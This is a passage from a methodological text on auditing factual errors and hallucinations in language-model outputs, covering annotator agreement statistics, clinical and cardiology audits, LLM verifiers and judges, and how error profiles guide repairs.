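At least two people should label each claim without seeing each other's answers. If that costs too much, they can both label a random part of the sample. In Ding and colleagues' project, a second annotator reviewed the first one's labels. A review catches slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. Even after this review and a further check with language models, an outside reader corrected dozens of labels. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative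 AI* (2026), doctors rated draft notes from their own appointments, so they knew what the patient had said. An outside annotator without a recording could not know this.

The last step is adjudication, in which the annotators or a third person settle the disagreements. The audit should keep the original labels and calculate agreement from them. After discussion, Zhu, Qi and Lau's annotators agreed on 99.7% of the sentences, and the researchers discarded the rest. That figure shows that people can reach a joint decision, but it is a poor measure of how reliable their separate judgments were.

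### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

When errors are rare, two annotators will agree on most claims by chance, simply because both accept nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of claims on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each marked the same number of errors at random. Suppose that two annotators check 100 claims:

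| | B marks an error | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A marks an error** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A accepts** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 90 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. The probability that both mark a claim by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both accept it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is so low because, as the table shows, both annotators marked only five of the 15 claims that at least one of them marked as errors.

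If the annotators had each marked 50 claims as errors and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. So kappa depends on how common errors are as well as on how well the annotators work. An audit should publish the full table so readers can see both.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works for larger groups, including those in which each person labels only some of the texts. It is

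α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. For ordered labels, such as severity grades from 1 to 3, larger gaps can count for more. If the calculation squares the gaps, a dispute between grades 1 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2.

### Agreement on different kinds of error

Annotators agree much more about some errors than others. The two people who traced the origin of numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a kappa of 0.89, whereas those who judged certainty for Belem and colleagues had an alpha of about 0.25. The comparison is rough because the first two were members of the research team and the others were recruits with little training. But the difference between the tasks would also produce such a gap, since annotators can look up a number's label in a file but have to judge for themselves how much doubt "suggests"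 expresses.

Like Mishra and colleagues' annotators, the six pairs of annotators in Zhu, Qi and Lau's study agreed less on the type of error than on whether there was one. Their kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 for the type of error and from 0.39 to 0.59 for whether there was one.

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked summaries of the same 30 hospital discharge letters. Their agreement on questions about content was only 0.22 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators. It was nearly the same for missing information (0.20), irrelevant details (0.20) and hallucinations (0.24). Agreement varied more by subject than by type of error. On a typical question about medical history, 92% of the clinicians gave the majority answer, compared with 69% on medication.

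The wording of the task caused some of the trouble with medication. The model had to "show temporary medication", and the clinicians disagreed about what that included. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not the discharge list, and the model called it "unchanged", which some clinicians considered a hallucination. The local coordinators had tried the evaluation tool for a week and reported no major problems, but a pilot that compared their answers might have exposed the ambiguity.

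Deschepper and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation, another measure of reliability, of 0.91 for the content questions. They explain the contrast with the low kappas partly by the large share of "yes" answers. Another explanation fits the figures closely. If a single rater's answers have reliability r, the average of k raters' answers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Fleiss' kappa for whether the content was correct was 0.24. With that value as the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.91 for 31 raters, so the higher figure probably describes the whole panel's average. For two raters, the formula gives 0.39. A large panel can therefore produce reliable averages even if its members often disagree, but an audit with two annotators per claim can't be expected to be as reliable.

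### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators who agree that a claim is wrong may still mark different words. If the evidence gives March 2024 and the output is "The trial ended in March 2023", one person might mark "2023" and another "March 2023". They disagree if the spans must match exactly, but agree if any overlap counts. Dividing the number of words both marked by the number that either marked gives a score of 1/2, or 0.5.

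Annotators disagree more about which words to mark in a distorted paraphrase than in a wrong date. When the evidence is that a drug helps patients with mild hypertension, a system might write "The drug helps patients with hypertension". The missing word "mild" isn't there to be marked, so an annotator could mark "helps", "patients with hypertension" or the whole sentence.

A useful rule is to mark the fewest words that an editor would have to replace, and to mark the nearest noun if a word is missing. Annotators still need practice to apply this rule. Deschepper and colleagues asked their clinicians to indicate the faulty content, but many did not follow the instructions, and the researchers could not analyse the results systematically. It is therefore better to measure agreement on claims first, and agreement on spans separately.

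### What experts notice with and without a list

The protocol must also tell annotators which errors to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested how much such guidance changes what experts find. They first analysed 68 answers to questions about scientific papers and grouped the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers.

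They then recruited ten other scientists and engineers through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers, and a retrieval system built on Mixtral-8x7B, a small model that is now old, answered them. In the first part of a two-hour session, the experts commented freely on the answers. In the second, they worked through a list of about 30 questions based on the error patterns. The table gives the number of experts who identified each error in each part:

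| Error | Unprompted | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed main point | 8 | 1 |
| Incomplete references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Eight experts found invented citations with the list, although the paper's text names only five of them. The system made up authors, journals and digital identifiers, often within references to real papers. Only one expert had checked the citations without a prompt, and another happened to notice a mistake in their own name. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know models commonly invent citations and had little time to check them. Expertise also helps less here than with other errors, because researchers can recognise a misreading of the method in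 their own paper at once but have to look up an identifier.

A list could also lead people to report errors that aren't there, since anyone who has to answer 30 questions about possible faults may feel they should find some. The study can't rule this out. The list always came second, and no group took a second look without it, so some of the new findings may also come just from spending more time with the answers.

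The results nevertheless suggest that the list mostly revealed real errors. It included a direct question about whether the numbers were correct, yet no expert reported invented numerical data in response. The large increase was in citation errors, where experts were told to check the author names, year, title and identifier. Anyone can confirm such an error by looking up the reference. With vaguer questions, such as whether an answer is "clear and concise", it would be harder to tell whether the question had led experts to report an error that wasn't there. Researchers could measure this effect by changing the order for half the experts and by including answers known to be correct.

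A list of error types can also make annotators overlook errors that aren't on it. While commenting freely, the experts found three kinds of invention that the original patterns did not include, one of which was false technical explanations. One answer contained the claim that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when it works by diffraction. Annotators should therefore read without a list before they use one, and the audit should record the two sets of findings separately.

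### An audit of medical notes by doctors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest audits of this kind. The researchers ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Each experiment produced 25 notes. Two doctors from a trained and tested group of 50 checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

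The doctors looked for clinically relevant omissions and for hallucinations, meaning anything in the note that the transcript doesn't support. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

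Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% reversed a clinically relevant fact. The others confused unrelated topics or added a cause that nobody had stated.

A larger share of hallucinations than omissions were major, so Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The hallucination and omission rates also have different denominators, so it is better to compare the number of errors per note, which was about 0.4 for hallucinations and 3.8 for omissions.

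Both rates pool results from several set-ups. One experiment, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The pooled results also seem to include notes that clinicians wrote for comparison. The best set-ups had one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes, but the researchers had refined the prompts on the same transcripts, so new consultations might produce more. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product supplied the first prompts. The main text gives no kappa for the doctors' original labels.

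A second scale combines the possible harm, from brief inconvenience for one patient to the death of several, with the likelihood of the error. The lowest likelihood grade is for errors that occur in fewer than 1% of cases. An experiment with 25 notes can't show that an error is this rare, because finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

Omissions also outnumber fabrications in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), a newer comparison of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.45 omissions and 0.24 fabrications per record, while doctors averaged 0.68 omissions and 0.28 fabrications.

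### Disagreement as noise or as ambiguity

Adjudication assumes that each claim has one correct label and that disagreement is noise from carelessness, fatigue or poor training. There is good evidence of such noise. *Averaging Bias* describes a recheck of 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged, in summaries that people had labelled faithful as a whole. A new annotator found 61 of the sentences unfaithful. People who judge a whole summary apparently tend to forgive a single bad sentence.

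On the other view, some texts have no single correct label, and forcing one on them discards information. Ding and colleagues therefore use two extra labels. "Out-Dependent" is for sentences that the document supports only with the help of outside knowledge. For example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and its summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times, which only a reader who knows golf would recognize as a paraphrase. "Ambiguous" is for sentences with several readings that would receive different labels. One summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007, but not the move, so it supports the sentence only if "in 2007" refers to the protests.

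Both views are right about some cases, and annotators can usually work out which one applies by discussing their disagreement. If one of them has overlooked something, the disagreement was noise. For example, Bao and colleagues' annotators disagreed about how serious an error was in another golf summary, which said a player tied "the record" by scoring two holes-in-one. The record in the article was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day, so the sentence is wrong. If the annotators differ over what background knowledge to allow, the rules need another entry. If each can defend a different reading of the same words, the audit should keep both labels.

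Ding and colleagues classed 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences as unfaithful and another 16% as dependent on outside knowledge or ambiguous. An audit could therefore report an error rate of 6% or 22% for the same text, depending on whether it counts the second group as errors, and the fairest solution is to give both figures. Across all the models, about 9% of sentences depended on outside knowledge and fewer than 1% were ambiguous, which suggests that better rules could settle most of the uncertain cases. But only two people labelled the sentences, and a larger group might have found more ways to interpret them.

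Calling a sentence ambiguous can also be a mistake. In one source text, Turkey claims that a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary changes "its airspace" to Syrian airspace. Bao and colleagues' annotators all marked the summary as wrong. Ding and colleagues relabelled the summary as ambiguous because of the word "its", although the natural reading is that Turkey meant its own airspace.

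## Labelling errors with language models

Language models label errors far more cheaply than people do. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) paid crowdworkers about $500 per 1,000 short texts to mark errors, while OpenAI's o3-mini did the same work for $3.60. But models also mislabel text, so a model's error count depends on its own labelling mistakes as well as the errors in the text.

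### The usual pipeline

Most automatic checkers work in four steps:

1. **Split** the text into claims.
2. **Find evidence** for each claim, usually by searching for the most relevant passages.
3. **Give a verdict** on whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. **Assign a type** to each error.

Each step can produce a false result, as these sentences about the fictitious drug trial show. The first three are correct, and the last contains the swapped number.

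| Step | Sentence | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | The drug may help patients with mild hypertension. | The claim loses the word "may" | False error |
| Find evidence | The trial ended in March 2024. | The search misses the line with the date | False error |
| Give a verdict | Average systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. | The verifier looks for a 4 and doesn't subtract | False error |
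| Assign a type | Average systolic pressure fell by 2 mmHg on the drug. | The model overlooks the placebo figure | A misattributed number becomes an invented fact |

To avoid mistakes in splitting the text into claims, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) has the model keep negations, quantities, time markers and words such as "may". The model doesn't receive the evidence at this stage, so it can't adjust the claims to fit it.

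Pronouns cause another problem, because nobody can check "He served as president" without knowing who "he" is. *Enoki* (2026) tested a program that replaces pronouns with the names they refer to before splitting the text. This improved error detection by about three percentage points on one dataset of answers written from supplied text, but made almost no difference on several others.

Splitting can also hide an error. *CLATTER* (2025) gives the example of a source that mentions two women named Ann Jansson, a former footballer and a race walker who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships. If a summary credits the footballer with the medal, a program may split it into "Ann Jansson is a former footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal". The source supports each claim separately, so the error goes undetected. Splitting too little can have a similar effect. In *Distill and Align Decomposition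 for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), models sometimes accepted a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

### An audit of a verifier's flags

Many evaluations count a claim as an error whenever a verifier flags it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, by Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, tested this assumption by checking every flag by hand.

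GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, 100 of them about individual patients. The answers were checked against four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers from memory, without seeing the guidelines, so its errors are not misreadings of supplied text.

GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, split the answers into claims. It compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, which gave 1,920 final answers.

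In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted claims 606 times. Many of these flags concerned the same claim, so the table also gives the number of distinct claims:

| Finding of the audit | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% | 75 |
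| Other source: the claim is correct according to another source, and the guidelines do not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% | 18 |
| Other version: the claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% | 8 |

Treating every flag as an error would therefore have roughly doubled the error count. The verifier did even worse when measured by distinct claims, as only 59 of the 160 it flagged (37%) were true errors.

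These figures may somewhat understate how often the verifier was right. A practising doctor reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the audit first classed as true errors, and moved three of them to the "other source" class. The paper describes no such review of the claims classed as verifier errors, so some of those may be true errors too.

The researchers also gave the flagged claims and the same passages to GPT-5.4. It refuted 234 of the 284 true errors, but also 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had classed as verifier errors. If the pipeline had flagged only claims that both models refuted, 61% of its flags would have been true errors. GPT-5.4 had written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its mistakes when checking them.

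Flags were more reliable when different searches led to the same verdict. Of the distinct claims flagged under all four search methods, 56% were true errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one.

### Repeated runs and missed errors

A single run found only 36% to 41% of the 59 true errors, depending on the search method, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the models and recommend three runs when finding most errors is important. However, each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so an error that one run did not flag may not have been in that run's answer. Checking the same text three times might therefore help less.

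These percentages also leave out errors that no run flagged. The doctor's blind check of 100 accepted claims gives an idea of how many there were. It found five errors. After weighting for the extra disputed claims in the sample, the estimated error rate among accepted claims is 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

Across the 14,274 claims the pipeline accepted, that rate implies about 450 missed errors, more than the 284 the verifier caught. The interval runs from 95 to 963 missed errors, so the verifier caught between 23% and 75% of all errors. Even this range may be too optimistic, because the doctor's sample came only from claims labelled "supported", and the pipeline also accepted "unverifiable" claims, which may be wrong more often.

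### Errors introduced by correction

GPT-5.4's rewrites fixed 38 of the 59 distinct true errors and weakened another eight into claims that were easier to defend. But they also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted.

The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. The correction step had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

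Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 errors to 32 answers containing an error, but this compares a count of claims with a count of answers. The number of erroneous claims fell from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold, and neither number includes the errors that the verifier accepted.

### The types of confirmed error

The audit sorted the 59 confirmed errors by type:

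| Type | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold, such as a wrong cut-off or dose | 25 | 42.4% |
| Strength or logic, such as "should be considered" becoming "is recommended" | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong patient population | 6 | 10.2% |
| Fabricated attribution, which cites part of a guideline for content it lacks | 6 | 10.2% |

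Masimov and colleagues infer that the model mostly gets details wrong and seldom invents content. The five errors among the accepted claims fit this view. Two of them gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

The design of the pipeline also favours this result. The verifier could refute a claim only if a passage contradicted it, so an invented claim on a subject that the guidelines don't cover would pass as unverifiable. The prompt also called for specific thresholds without hedging, which probably increased the number of wrong figures. The profile therefore describes the errors this verifier could catch in answers written from memory, and a system that summarises supplied guidelines might have a very different profile.

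### Verifiers that are too strict

Verifiers often reject correct claims because they require too close a match with the evidence. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 claims from research papers. Five models checked each claim against ten passages retrieved from the paper it came from, so the right verdict was always "supported". The models gave that verdict 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the search method.

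The researchers read 150 of the wrong verdicts, 30 from each model:

| Cause | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier had the right passage but wanted a detail repeated exactly | 83 | 55% |
| The search did not find the supporting passage | 54 | 36% |
| The program could not read the verifier's output | 13 | 9% |

One claim was that a program scored 44.91% for how closely its outlines of objects in images matched the true ones. GPT-5-mini did not confirm the exact figure and answered "not determined".

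Better retrieval may prevent more of these mistakes than the table suggests. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the correct paragraph directly, its accuracy rose from 85% to 96%, and o4-mini's rose from 90% to 99%. That removed well over half of both models' errors, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by less than two percentage points.

A test set needs both supported and unsupported claims, because a test with only supported claims can't show whether a verifier accepts false ones. The small model Qwen2.5-7B accepted slightly more of the 500 supported claims than GPT-5-mini did, which made it look more accurate. But on a set of reviewers' claims whose correct labels varied, it was right only 21% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5-mini. The verifier that accepted 19 of 53 unsupported numbers in papers by AI agents was too lenient.

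### Judges that favour true inputs

A judge's mistakes distort results most when they vary with the factor under study. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured how much less faithful models become when their input conflicts with what they learned in training. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, then made false versions by swapping in other real names, dates and places, and fictional versions with made-up ones. Nine open-weight models put the facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. To count as faithful, a sentence had to repeat the supplied fact, even if that fact was false.

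A language-model judge rated each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The penalty in the table is the difference between the average ratings for true and false inputs. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Judge | Agreement with people, 540 texts used to tune the prompt | Agreement, 108 other texts | Penalty for false inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
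| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they might have concluded that false inputs made the models clearly less faithful. On the tuning texts, 81% of its ratings were within one point of the human ratings, so there was little sign of a problem. Its ratings of the 108 texts kept out of tuning showed how unreliable it was.

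Even the penalty of 0.05 could be due entirely to bias in the judge, Kimi K3. On the texts that people also rated, its ratings were 0.35 points too high for true inputs but only 0.16 too high for false ones, a difference of 0.19, which is nearly four times the penalty.

Context-memory conflict occurred in individual texts. One input falsely dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, which was unfaithful to the input. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl, because he had not yet been born. Such cases were too rare to affect the averages much. An extra instruction to treat the supplied facts as authoritative also made almost no difference.

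### Detectors on unfamiliar tasks

A detector that works well on one task may do poorly on another. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people had marked the faulty words, giving 6,461 texts from six tasks. It scores detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The table shows three of the seven detectors tested. The first is a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, one of the six datasets, and the second is a small model trained on the synthetic dataset PsiloQA. The third is GPT-5-mini, which was given only a prompt.

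| Task | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from supplied text | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Data-to-text | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Translation | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Answers from memory | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Biographies | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth did best on the two tasks whose test texts came entirely from that dataset. Its score for summaries was 0.84 on RAGTruth texts but 0.32 on *FaithBench* texts.

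The trained detectors also tended to reproduce the error rates of their training data. Errors are rare in the RAGTruth summaries, and the detector trained on them marked too few errors in other summaries. In the PsiloQA training set, 96% of the texts contain errors, and the detector trained on it marked too many where errors were rare. A difference in measured error rates between two tasks may therefore come partly from the detector.

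GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans it missed:

| Category | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error by the human annotators | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the 64% is right, about 16% of all the human marks in the benchmark are questionable. But the 64% comes from a model's judgments, which Huang and Lane did not have people check. "Labelling error" is also a broad category that includes acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences, duplicate marks and stray fragments of a longer error. An annotator with a stricter standard of support could defend some of these marks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini are both OpenAI models, so they may share a standard that differs from the annotators'. Having people recheck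 a random sample of the missed spans would give a better estimate.

### Marking the same words as people

Models and people often mark different words as errors, but so do two people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured this for English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. The table gives F1 scores for pairs of human annotators and for four models paired with people. Two spans match if they share at least one character. In every row but the first, they must also have the same severity or type.

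| Errors compared | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Additions | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, a common type, but not on minor errors or most of the rarer types. A model's error profile could therefore overstate the share of common types. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, and the researchers turned off or limited reasoning in three of them.

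At least 80% of the character positions the models gave for errors did not match the words they quoted. The researchers instead searched for the quoted words and used the first match, which may be the wrong one if a phrase occurs more than once.

Low agreement with people doesn't always mean the model is wrong. Kasner and colleagues examined 216 annotations by six models without knowing which model had made them. They judged 49.5% fully correct, compared with about 45% of 108 annotations by crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers had passed a qualifying test. The comparison is rough because half of the model annotations came from a different task, detecting propaganda, and no second person repeated the judgments. The models often found a real problem but gave it the wrong type. They also flagged harmless rounding as misleading, and sometimes misread the data, for instance by claiming that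 wind speeds were missing when the data included them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Naming the type of error

Models, like people, are worse at naming the type of an error than at detecting it. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 texts. Some were correct, and the others contained a deliberate error of one of six types. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the six types and the "no error" label, was 60.5%, and GPT-5's was 49.1%. The general models did especially badly on false links between statements, such as a reversed cause and effect, and none got more than 27% of these right.

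Two small models that Bai and colleagues had trained on similar artificial errors scored 91% and 92%. But on FRANK, a dataset of real errors in summaries, the better of the two scored 77.2%, hardly more than GPT-5's 76.5%. The scoring was coarser on FRANK because the error types did not match exactly. Even so, the trained models seem to have mainly learned to recognise errors made by the same procedure as those in their training data.

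Agreement also depends on how much of the evidence a judge has to combine. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a judge checked records of AI agents working together on industrial tasks. It found 92.2% of the cases that people had labelled as errors, and 79.7% of its flags were right. Its kappa with people was at least 0.595 for types of error that a reader can identify from one place in the record, such as factual errors, but at most 0.211 for logical errors and wrong references, which require comparing several steps.

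Letting a model create its own categories doesn't avoid the problem. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) gave models 297 faulty outputs with the correct answers and asked them to identify the main error in each. A second step grouped the errors into a report. The best models identified the same error as a human annotator in about two thirds of cases, even though they didn't have to decide whether each output was faulty.

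### When to use a model's labels

The human check that a model's labels need depends on their purpose:

| Purpose | Human check |
|---|---|
| Finding errors for an editor to fix | Confirm each flag before changing the text |
| Estimating an error rate | Check random samples of both flagged and accepted claims |
| Comparing systems or conditions | Check a sample from each one and compare the judge's bias |
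| Reporting an error profile | Confirm the types in a weighted sample and measure agreement for each type |

Weighting the samples of flagged and accepted claims corrects the model's count. In the cardiology audit, 284 of the verifier's 606 flags were true errors, and the verifier missed roughly 450 others, which makes about 740 errors in total. Its count of 606 is fairly close to that total only because the 322 flags that the audit did not class as true errors partly offset the errors it missed. A count can therefore look accurate even though the verifier is wrong about most of the individual errors. The judge that compared levels of certainty was likewise less dependable on a single pair of texts than on average.

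Auditors must not use the human sample to write or tune the prompt, as DeepSeek's fall from 0.56 to 0.35 shows. They also need a new sample if they change the model, the prompt, the search method or the kind of text, because any of these can change the errors the checker makes.

Disagreements between two models can help people choose which claims to check. In the cardiology audit, the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong far more often than the others. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person settled the disagreements. The models agreed on 60% of the claims when judging from the authors' replies and on 57% when judging from the papers. In about one disagreement in ten, the person rejected both labels. The final labels matched separate human labels for 90.3% of 300 claims, but this figure measures the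 models and the person together, so it doesn't justify using either model alone.

People can also annotate by correcting a model's marks. Almaghout and colleagues cite translation research in which this exposed errors that people had missed and reduced annotation time by up to 12%. But seeing a model's marks may influence annotators, so auditors still need a separate blind sample to measure how many errors remain.

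## What an error profile implies for repairs and research

If an audit finds that most of a system's errors are unsupported claims, the obvious conclusion is to reduce unsupported claims first. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The audit measured the profile well.
2. Errors of the same type share a cause.
3. A repair removes those errors without adding others.
4. Frequency, weighted by harm, measures how important a type is.

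Any of them can fail, and the team may then repair the wrong part of the system.

### Whether the profile is accurate

Poor sampling or labelling can change the ranking of error types in a profile, and profiles of causes are especially hard to measure. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) defines 16 types of error and groups them by the stage that caused them. The stages are chunking (cutting documents into passages), retrieval, reranking (sorting the retrieved passages and keeping the best) and generation. The researchers labelled 377 wrong answers by hand, then compared their labels with those of a program that combines fixed rules with a language model.

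| Stage blamed | By people | By the program |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 (20%) | 83 (22%) |
| Retrieval | 161 (43%) | 127 (34%) |
| Reranking | 46 (12%) | 45 (12%) |
| Generation | 93 (25%) | 122 (32%) |

A team using the human labels would work on retrieval, but the program's labels make retrieval and generation look equally important. The totals also don't show how often the labels disagreed on individual answers. The program chose the same stage as the researchers 57.8% of the time and the same error type 40.3% of the time.

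### One type of error, several causes

Suppose a summary of the fictitious drug trial gives the end date as March 2023 instead of March 2024. The search may have returned an outdated page. It may have returned the right page, but the system then passed the wrong passage to the model. The model may have miscounted from the start date, or miscopied the year while writing. The error looks the same in all four cases, but each needs a different repair.

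Three of Leung and colleagues' examples show this in a real system. Each question concerned the prison sentences of two defendants, and each answer gave only one:

| Missing sentence | What went wrong | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Y. Nelson's | The search did not find the passage | Retrieval |
| H. Price's | The search found the passage, but the reranker ranked it too low to reach the model | Reranking |
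| Q. Ruiz's | The model confused facts about the two defendants | Generation |

An annotator who saw only the answers would label all three as omissions. Passing more passages to the model might have helped with Price but probably not with Ruiz.

Even a full record of an agent's steps may not reveal the cause of an error. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that changing an early search can change the questions an agent asks later. A suspicious step is therefore only a candidate cause until someone changes it and reruns the agent.

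### Finding the evidence and judging it

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. A small model with 9 billion parameters checked 293 claims, some based on Wikipedia and others from real fact-checks. It first searched small collections that contained only evidence chosen by human annotators. It then searched the full collections, which held millions of passages. The table covers errors on claims for which the annotators had identified evidence:

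| What happened to the evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The system dropped it when choosing passages | 2 | 3 |
| The model had all of it but gave the wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| The system failed to produce a valid result | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Better search could have prevented almost none of the errors with the small collections, but most errors with the full collections involved missing evidence. The columns are not fully comparable, because real-world claims had a looser test in the full collections, where a passage from every cited page counted as complete evidence even if it was the wrong passage. Missing evidence also doesn't prove that the search caused an error. The system was right about 23 of the 60 real-world claims for which a cited page was absent, presumably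 because other pages helped.

Letting the model search repeatedly was an ineffective repair. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several procedures for doing this, and none recovered more than a few of the 17 to 29 percentage points of accuracy lost in moving to the full collections.

The study also found two causes of needless abstention. In the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 33 claims even though it had complete evidence and the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The model abstained on 15 of these, and an automatic rule replaced its verdict on the other 18. One of those 18 claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict didn't match the reasoning, the rule changed the answer to "not enough information".

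Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, tested whether diagnosing the cause of an error leads to better repairs. Their program sorts wrong answers into four types, finds the earliest faulty step and applies a repair designed for that type. It did better than rerunning the system in all six set-ups. In one, it corrected 21.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.2% for rerunning. However, one of the four types covers answers that were right but in the wrong format, so some of the repairs did not correct a factual error. The test also used only answers already known to be wrong, so it didn't measure how often the program would damage correct ones.

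### Changing the format of the input

Conversely, one cause can produce several types of error. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two language models the complete play-by-play records of 30 professional basketball games and asked for a summary of each game. They supplied each record in three formats: the original text, a table with one row per play, and JSON, a structured format that gave the player, action, distance and score of each play separate labels.

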